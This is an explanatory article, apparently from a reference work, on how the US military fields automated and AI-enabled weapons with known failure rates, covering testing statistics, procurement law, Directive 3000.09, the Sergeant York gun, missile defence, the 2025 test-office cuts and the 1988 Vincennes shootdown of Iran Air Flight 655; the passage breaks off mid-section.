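# Fielding military AI systems with documented failure rates: procurement, accident reporting and attribution

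## What a failure rate is and who decides to field a weapon

Military automated and AI-enabled systems help find, identify, choose or attack targets. Since the 1980s warships and missile batteries have carried computers that sort radar contacts and can launch interceptors with little human input. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which engineers derive a program's behaviour from example data instead of writing every rule by hand. Armed forces use these systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, suggest targets to commanders and guide drones that have lost their radio link.

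All of these systems make mistakes, and the organisations that buy them often know a good deal about those mistakes beforehand from tests or earlier accidents. They still field many of the systems, meaning that they issue them to units for use in operations. Whether a decision to field a system was sensible depends on what the buyers knew, what else they could have used and what they did after the first accidents. The fullest records concern older American weapons, because most files on recent AI systems are secret or unfinished.

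### Misses, false alarms and rare targets

A failure rate is the share of uses in which a system does the wrong thing. A system that looks for targets can miss a real one, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a friendly, civilian or harmless object as a target. Designers can usually trade one error for the other. If they lower the threshold for an alarm, the system will miss fewer attackers but flag more airliners. A single accuracy figure, the share of all judgements that were right, counts both errors together.

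An accuracy figure also leaves out what the software is used for. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) points out that 90% accuracy is impressive in software that recommends shoes but alarming in software that has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. The paper then treats the figure as a 10% chance that the weapon picks a hospital or a church, which does not follow. The errors might all be launchers that the software missed, or they might all be hospitals that it mistook for launchers, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which.

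Suppose a radar is following 1,000 tracks, each of them one object in the air, and 5 are hostile. The system flags 98% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 995. That gives 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 true alarms and 0.005 × 995 = 4.975 false ones. About half the alarms are false, so an alarm alone gives an operator only about even odds that the track is hostile. The system's overall accuracy is still 99.5%, but a system that never raised an alarm would also be 99.5% accurate, because 995 of the 1,000 tracks are harmless.

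Statisticians call the share of real targets among all the objects a system examines the base rate. The same detector, with the same two error rates, performs very differently as the base rate falls:

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 49 | 4.75 | 9% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.98 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 5.0 | 95% |

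The top row resembles a test range with equal numbers of targets and decoys, but war can look more like the bottom row. In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, the imaginary detector above, whose error rates are not Patriot's, would raise about twenty false alarms for every real one. To give each alarm an even chance of being real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.025%.

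The risk of failure also depends on the conditions and the number of uses. A rate measured over desert in clear weather may not hold in snow, in smoke or under jamming. If a weapon fails on average once in 1,000 uses, a unit that fires it ten times will probably see no failures, but an army that fires it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one.

### What a short test can show

Live tests are usually small because missiles are expensive and range time is scarce. A programme may get a handful of firings, or a few dozen, before somebody has to decide about production. If none of them fails, people may be tempted to call the weapon reliable on too little evidence.

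If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with n failure-free trials at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, n trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and ten with a rate of up to about 26% (3/n gives 30% because the approximation is rough for small n). To show that false alarms occur on no more than 0.5% of harmless tracks, testers need about 600 harmless tracks without a false alarm. A single false alarm among those 600 raises the upper bound to nearly 0.8%.

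A weapon that succeeds in ten of ten firings may be excellent, but the test has not ruled out that it fails a quarter of the time. The rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble actual use, so 600 passes by the same aircraft on one clear afternoon provide much less evidence than 600 independent, representative trials. Simulation can supply thousands more trials, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

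### Systems that learn from data

Testers of hand-written software check the program against a specification, a document that describes what the program should do with each kind of input. When the program doesn't match the specification, an engineer can usually trace the error to particular lines of code and rewrite them.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain why machine learning upsets this procedure. Engineers choose a data set and a training objective, which together produce the system's behaviour. Nobody has written down what the system should do with a half-hidden lorry at dusk, so testers have no written requirement to check it against. Because a finite data set can't cover every battlefield situation, Kroll and Berzins conclude that performance in real use will be lower than in the laboratory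 or on the range. Performance can also fall over time as conditions diverge from the data, and an adversary can cause this deliberately. Engineers can sometimes set limits on a system's behaviour and prove that anything within them is safe, but the proof rests on assumptions about the world that are hard to confirm.

Learned systems have the advantage that engineers can test them far more times than they can test a missile. They can run an image classifier over a million stored pictures and measure its error rate on those pictures very precisely. The remaining uncertainty is whether the pictures resemble what the classifier will see in war.

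Frequent updates make a failure rate harder to estimate. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, so 300 failure-free trials of the March version are only indirect evidence about the April version. Nagy and Miller sketch a case in which a ship's maintenance team loads new training data into a weapon over a poor connection at sea. The download breaks off several times and the checks that should reveal a corrupted file also fail, so the crew has a weapon whose chance of malfunction nobody can determine.

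Diagnosing a failure is no easier, because a learned model's output comes from many numerical weights acting together and no single line of code is at fault. Nagy and Miller list 31 possible root causes, from mislabelled data to operators who trust the machine too much, and at least 15 weapon functions in which they could arise. Safety engineers therefore have 465 combinations to consider. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a thorough code check of any function whose failure would be dangerous enough to count as critical, but such a check is impractical for learned functions. Nagy and Miller propose giving a human a part in the function, which lowers its criticality rating so that the code check is no longer necessary.

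The human supervisor may not catch the errors. Kroll and Berzins summarise research on automation that found human supervisors are often ineffective because alarms tire them, they lose track of which mode the machine is in, and their own skills fade without practice. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a weapon gets a better safety rating because a person is watching, tests ought to cover the person and the machine together, with a realistic proportion of false alarms. This will matter more if the Pentagon gives AI a larger role in targeting. According to a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

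When tests settle so little, records of performance in service matter more, and it is not clear that anyone will keep them. For a report of October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses these answers.

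### From requirement to fielding

In the United States, a weapon normally begins as a requirement, a statement by one of the armed services of what its users need, often with numerical targets. If the requirement sets no limit on false alarms, no later test can fail the weapon for raising too many. A programme office turns the requirement into a contract. The developer and the government's engineers then run developmental tests in controlled conditions to find faults and check the design against its specification. In the operational tests that follow, ordinary military users use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. For major programmes, the Pentagon test office (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) judges the results independently.

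An acquisition official decides whether to produce a weapon, and the service decides which units get it. Larger programmes require a more senior official. US law requires major programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production but doesn't require the weapon to do well, so an official may lawfully buy one that did badly. In a separate process, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The worse the rating, the more senior the official who has to accept the risk.

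In wartime, a commander can report an urgent need, which triggers faster procedures meant to deliver equipment within months or a couple of years. Under a law that Congress passed in 2002 and later widened, the Secretary of Defense can set aside ordinary rules on requirements, testing and contracting when a lack of equipment is causing deaths. The 2002 text still called for a quick operational assessment and for officials to report any deficiencies to whoever decided on deployment. But the procedures could not make a deficiency an automatic bar to deployment, so Congress had allowed for commanders to receive equipment with known faults.

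The ordinary route was changing for autonomous weapons in late 2026. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (now styled Secretary of War), signed a memorandum creating Project Agincourt, a plan for a separate autonomous warfare command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a small Pentagon office will prototype a new purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. That office is responsible for technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force would then both run the operational tests and deploy the weapon, two jobs that the ordinary route tries to keep separate.

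### Directive 3000.09

Weapons that choose their own targets may have to pass a further review under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A human-supervised weapon lets the operator monitor and stop it, and a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

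The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that US policy prohibits none of these. The policy's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate March paper from the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this phrase does not mean a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

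The testing rules are more concrete. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Designers must make the system robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and the officials who approve the weapon decide what level is acceptable.

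Before formal development, a covered weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack are exempt, and this exemption covers the usual work of older automated air defences.

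Outsiders can see little of how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

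The directive also covers only weapons. Software that ranks targets for a human to approve can fall outside it, although a strike may depend more on that software than on the missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the definition cover any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. That would close part of the gap, but software that only recommends targets would still be excluded. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for a smaller change, an update to the existing terms.

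The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by 3 September and review it every year afterwards. No press announcement of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text was probably still in force. Congress may legislate before a new version appears. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would write the review process into law and require systems to record how they select targets. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

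### Accepting a known fault

A known fault is not in itself a reason to keep a weapon out of service, because units without it will use something else that also fails. For example, a base might expect 20 drone attacks a month and have guns that stop 10 of them. A new system would stop 16 but, judging by its tests, might fire on a friendly aircraft once in several years. A commander who waits for a better version accepts six more hits a month to avoid a rare disaster, so waiting is not obviously the cautious choice.

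Hegseth wrote this reasoning into the rules for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use and allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a Pentagon statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November.

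Counting delay as a risk is sound, but a few trials cannot establish that the risk of failure is "low or manageable", because a system that fails one use in four can still pass ten trials in a row. The paperwork also favors approval, since an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If approvals do not also require an explanation, the reasons for accepting a fault may never be recorded.

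A reasoned acceptance would put at least these things on record:

- the failure rate, split into misses and false alarms, with the task, the conditions and the number of trials behind it
- how often units expect to use the weapon, and so how many failures to expect
- the alternative, including doing nothing, and how often that fails
- who bears the risk, since the soldiers whom a weapon protects and the airline passengers overhead are different people
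- the limits on use, what the crews have been told, and the date or event that reopens the decision
- the name of the official who accepted the risk

Limits on a weapon's use deserve more thought than they usually get, because the choice is seldom between full use and none. Larry Lewis, an analyst whose work Brookings cites, suggests that an unmanned system can hold its fire and move closer to confirm a target, since losing a machine is more acceptable than killing the wrong people.

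### After an accident

Armed forces run two kinds of investigation into accidents. A safety investigation is meant only to prevent a repeat. Investigators usually shield witness statements from use in discipline or in court so that witnesses will speak candidly, and much of the file may stay closed to the public. An accountability investigation establishes facts and fault, and it can lead to discipline, compensation or prosecution, which gives witnesses a reason to say less. One accident may prompt both, and their findings can differ in emphasis.

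Attribution also has two meanings. Causal attribution means deciding what produced the failure. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists human error, breakdowns between human and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes, and several of these can act at once. Attributing responsibility means deciding which person, organisation or state answers for the result. A false alarm may cause a shooting, while the person responsible is an official who knew the false-alarm rate and sent the weapon out without telling its crew. If the weapon uses a system built with machine learning, investigators may never be able to explain why the software marked a particular object as a target, but they can still ask who had seen the test results and who signed off on the risk.

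## The Sergeant York gun, missile defence and the Pentagon's test office

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted an anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its tanks and shoot down Soviet attack helicopters. Its existing gun, the Vulcan, could not reach a helicopter that hovered several kilometres away and fired missiles. Ford Aerospace built the Sergeant York by mounting two 40 mm cannon and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter on the hull of an old M48 tank. A computer sorted the radar contacts, ranked them by threat and aimed the guns at the most dangerous one, and the gunner decided whether to fire.

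To get the gun quickly, the Army left two competing companies largely alone while they built prototypes. It chose Ford's prototype in 1981 and ordered production guns in 1982, before engineers had fixed the faults found in the prototypes. The radar had trouble distinguishing low-flying helicopters from the ground behind them. The system often took more than ten seconds to fire after finding a target, long enough for a helicopter to drop back behind a hill. At a demonstration for American and British officers in early 1982, the guns swung towards the reviewing stand and several people hurt themselves diving for cover. According to press accounts, the computer once targeted a latrine's ventilation fan, probably because the software misidentified the turning blades as a rotor.

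The Army had reasons to keep buying the gun. Soviet helicopters were a real threat, and no other replacement for the Vulcan was close to ready. The contract gave the Army options to buy more guns at fixed prices, and those options would lapse if it waited for better test results. Army officials also saw the faults as normal for a new weapon and thought Ford could correct them on later guns. Each argument makes some sense, but together they meant that no test result could have stopped the programme, because even a bad one was treated as a reason to buy the guns and repair them.

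In 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back further orders until the gun had gone through more realistic tests. In the spring and early summer of 1985, crews used it in mock battles in California and fired it at drones in New Mexico. Weinberger cancelled it that August. He said it offered too little improvement to justify the cost, and that Soviet helicopters now carried missiles that outranged it. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion and received a few dozen of the 618 guns it had planned to buy. Cancellation avoided roughly $3 billion in further spending.

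The best-known prosecution connected with the gun concerned costs, not performance. In December 1985 a grand jury indicted General Dynamics, which had lost the competition to Ford, and four current or former executives for allegedly mischarging the costs of their prototype. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1987.

### A report but no veto

Congress had changed the law on weapons testing before the York's final tests. Until 1983 each service ran the operational tests of its own weapons, and the results went up a chain of officials who mostly wanted the weapon. The Senate then voted 91 to 5 to create an independent testing office, according to an August 2026 letter to the Pentagon from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The York's early test failures and the jamming of M16 rifles in Vietnam helped to prompt the law, according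 to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Pentagon did not install the office's first director until 1985, in time for him to observe the York's final tests. Congress added a duty to oversee live-fire tests, in which testers shoot real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft, after a dispute over unrealistic tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle.

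For each programme on its oversight list, the office approves the plan for operational and live-fire tests, checks that the services ran the tests as planned and evaluates the results, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The manufacturer may not take part in the operational tests. Before a major programme enters full-rate production, the director must report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if ordinary troops can carry out the mission with it. Suitability covers matters such as reliability, maintenance and safety, so an accurate gun that keeps breaking down may be effective but unsuitable. Until Congress has the report, the service can build only an initial batch, often 10% of the planned total.

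The director cannot veto a purchase. POGO notes, for example, that the Secretary and Congress went ahead with the F-35 fighter although the office had reported serious deficiencies. One argument for this arrangement is that a director with a veto would decide which risks soldiers run without being accountable if they lost the war. Under the 1983 law, the Secretary makes that decision with the director's written warning on record.

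The office's influence therefore depends on people reading its reports. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. If a service tests badly, the office tells Congress and the press reports it. But the law requires the director's report only before full-rate production, so a programme that never formally reaches that stage can put weapons into service without one.

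### Missile defence, fielded in 2004

That gap allowed the Pentagon to put Ground-based Midcourse Defense into service. The system was built to stop a small number of long-range missiles, mainly from North Korea. A rocket launched from a silo in Alaska or California carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle steers itself into the incoming warhead and destroys it on impact. Its sensors and software have to tell the warhead from debris and decoys, and a person has no time to correct a mistake in the last seconds.

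On 17 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the first interceptors would be in service in 2004. Six days earlier a test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket, which left the record at five hits in eight attempts. The tests were easier than real attacks because the interceptor used a slower substitute rocket, a beacon on the target helped with tracking, and the crews knew when the target would fly. Even if the tests had been a fair sample of real attacks, the true hit rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to about 91% (at 95% confidence).

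In January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, had already freed the new Missile Defense Agency from the ordinary rules on requirements and acquisition. The agency would field what it had and improve it in steps, without first proving that the system met a preset standard. Because the interceptors were installed under a development programme, the Pentagon did not have to make the full-rate production decision that would have required a report from the test office. In early 2003 the administration also sought an explicit exemption from the operational testing law, but senators objected and Congress did not grant it. The test office still assessed the programme every year, but unfavourable assessments did not delay deployment.

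Crews installed the first interceptor in its silo in July 2004. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. The agency started installing a newer kill vehicle in 2008, before it had hit a target. It missed twice in 2010 and first hit a target in 2014. From 1999 to December 2023, the system hit its target in 12 of 20 intercept tests, counting a 2019 test that used two interceptors as one. The later tests were harder, and from 2017 they included targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. Twelve hits in 20 tests are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

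Defenders of the 2002 decision argue that a partial defence is better than none. The United States could not stop even one long-range missile, North Korea was developing missiles and nuclear weapons, and Rumsfeld said crews and engineers would learn from having a system in place. A defence that works half the time might save a city, and an attacker with only a few missiles could no longer count on any of them arriving.

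Defenders also point out that commanders would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has a 60% chance of a hit and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. But the failures are probably not independent, because interceptors of the same design can share a fault. Engineers traced the second miss of 2010 to vibration that upset the kill vehicle's guidance unit, and other kill vehicles of that model had the same unit. If there is a 20% chance that a shared fault defeats every interceptor, the chance of a hit cannot exceed 80%, however many are fired.

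A partial missile defence is better than none if the money has no better use and leaders know how partial the defence is. The system has cost tens of billions of dollars, so it is at least debatable that the money had no better use. Whether leaders understood the system's limits was in doubt from the start. In March 2003, when the interceptors had hit five of eight targets, Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told senators to expect effectiveness in the range of 90%. A president who believed him might have taken risks with North Korea that he would have avoided if he had expected the interceptors to work about half the time.

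### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office. He wrote in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid fielding. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It also ended all contractor support within a week. Estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of contract staff at between 100 and 200, more than the office employed directly.

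A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Action officers, the staff who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the Pentagon's raw test results. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes.

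| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Annual budget | $336.1 million (enacted for 2026) | $112.4 million (requested for 2027) |
| Live-fire testing within that budget | $108.1 million | $11.0 million |

Descriptions of the staff cut range from "more than half" to about three-quarters, mainly because they start from different staffing totals. The higher figure compares the 30 remaining civilian posts with the 126 authorised. The lower figure compares 46 people with the 94 who worked there before the order, including military staff.

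The oversight list had held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, so the loss of 92 in a year was unusually large. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Military Times' account of GAO's findings, reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon in August 2026 what part the staff cuts had played.

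The office's decision to stop overseeing operational tests of the XM7 is hard to defend on the evidence. The XM7 is the Army's new infantry rifle, which has a computerised sight and fires a new calibre of ammunition. As POGO points out, the office's own latest annual report had found that the rifle and sight had a "low probability" of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The office still oversees the rifle's live-fire tests, but those do not show whether a squad fights better with the rifle.

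The reorganisation's treatment of AI is more worrying in the long run. It abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office had issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, five months before Hegseth's order. New units for cyber and for space regained staff faster than most of the office, but the reorganisation created no equivalent unit for AI. If a machine-learning system must be tested again whenever engineers retrain it, testers will have more work as such weapons spread.

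Many new systems may never reach the testers. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the ordinary steps and falls outside the test office's explicit legal mandate. In 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to watch more of these programmes. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110, and that action officers worried the services could choose the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Rumsfeld's special exemption for missile defence in 2002 was similar, but it applied to one agency, while every service can use the fast route.

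### Duplication, delay and the evidence for them

The Pentagon argues that the office slowed weapons down and duplicated the work of the services, which have their own test organisations. It said in 2025 that the cuts would return the office to its legal role as an overseer, and Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but is "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown over the years.

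The published evidence for this case is thin. *Test subject*, an article in Global Defence Technology, reports that when the magazine's reporter asked what the internal review had concluded, an official pointed back to Hegseth's memorandum. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to explain within 60 days how the reorganisation had affected testing, and by May 2026 the explanation was overdue. The Pentagon has not published a figure for the delay the office caused. The claimed saving also looks too high, since the 2027 request is about $224 million below the 2026 budget.

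Some of the delay may instead come from involving testers too late. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to involve testers when officials first plan how to buy a weapon, and to test in repeated rounds. It had found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely left out early involvement. Testers who first see a weapon when its design is nearly finished will find faults when those take longest to fix, and will seem to have caused the delay. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part.

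The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that the cuts would waste far more money on bad equipment than they saved. The York gun offers some support for this, because cancelling it saved about ten times what Hegseth expected the cuts to save in a year, without adjusting for inflation. But the York is the best example for critics of the cuts, and a fair estimate would also have to count the programmes that the office delayed for no benefit.

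Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the test office, suspected that the administration wanted fewer obstacles for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. "No testers, no failures," he told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense made a similar charge in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) and predicted that the shield's space-based interceptors would do badly in real tests. Neither gave direct evidence of this motive. Their concern about the programme itself is reasonable, because Golden Dome is far more ambitious than the system Bush ordered in 2002 and the office has lost its missile defence directorate.

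Zacharias also predicted that the reduced office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. The office has continued to work, issuing an annual report in March 2026 and warning that the Air Force still had to complete adequate testing of a new fuze for its largest bunker-busting bomb, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. Its warning of a greater risk rests largely on the testimony of action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. A year is too short to judge the effect of the cuts, because faults in new weapons can take years to show and fewer people are now looking for them.

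### Reports withdrawn and money partly restored

On 30 July 2026 the test office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is plausible for future reports but is a weak reason to withdraw old ones, because any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded them years ago and POGO has since republished them in its own archive.

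Warren and Norcross replied that the law requires an unclassified version of each annual report with no controls on its distribution. If the Pentagon restricts the distribution of future reports, Congress will still receive them, but reporters and outside experts will not. The test office can't block a purchase, and without public reports it would have much less power to embarrass the people who make one.

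Hegseth had not reversed the cuts by early December 2026, but the office's civilian posts had risen from 30 to 45. Its director, Amy Henninger, was also trying to restore some of the supervisory rank that her deputies had lost. Congress resisted the cuts too, and its defence act for 2026 obliges the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The next request, in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), was nevertheless for a third of the previous year's sum, while the total request for military research, development and testing rose by more than 60%.

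A subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) responded in June with a draft that would give the office $127.4 million, $15 million more than the Pentagon wanted but far below the 2026 level. The bill tracker BillSponsor lists a section on the office's deputy directors in the House's defence policy bill for 2027. Neither the spending nor the policy for 2027 was settled by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments.

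## Aegis warships: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024

Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system that protects many US Navy ships from air attack. The first cruiser to carry it entered service in January 1983, and two cruisers of that class have since shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes misread accurate data from Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, whose crew depended on equipment that had been failing for weeks, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Both of the fighter's crew members survived.

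### What Aegis automated

The Aegis radar can follow many aircraft at once. The computers give each one a track number, work out its course, speed and altitude, and exchange tracks with other ships over a data link. For identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Some IFF modes are only for military aircraft, while both military aircraft and airliners use Mode III. Crews can set rules, for example to label very high and very fast tracks as assumed enemies. The system can also match targets to weapons and guide the missiles.

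The Aegis system could not tell one type of aircraft from another. In 1988 its radar display didn't show operators how large a contact was, so an Airbus and a fighter looked the same. People had to decide what the aircraft was, and on 3 July Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself.

### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes was already in a gun battle when Iran Air Flight 655 took off. Iranian boats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and Vincennes opened fire on them at 06:43 UTC, entering Iranian waters during the fight. At 06:47 the airliner left for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Standing orders required US ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

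The Navy later reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes. The timeline is in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the report of the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis data (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner over the runway |
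| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | 15 | about 11,000 | Reports of falling altitude begin shortly afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 | over 12,000 | Rogers turns the firing key |
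| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The F-14 label came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the range from which his equipment accepted replies did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds, he was checking for replies from the airfield while the airliner flew away. He picked up a military code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from an aircraft on the ground whose signal the weather had carried unusually far. The airliner sent only its ordinary Mode III code.

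Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian frequency, because he was busy climbing and had to talk to two control centres. One officer on the ship jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on the air picture over an internal voice circuit, began to report that the aircraft was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

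### Why the crew reported a descent

The displays made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing. A console gave its current altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding traces this problem to the 1970s, when the RCA Corporation was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, argued fiercely for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy gave its comments on the written specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

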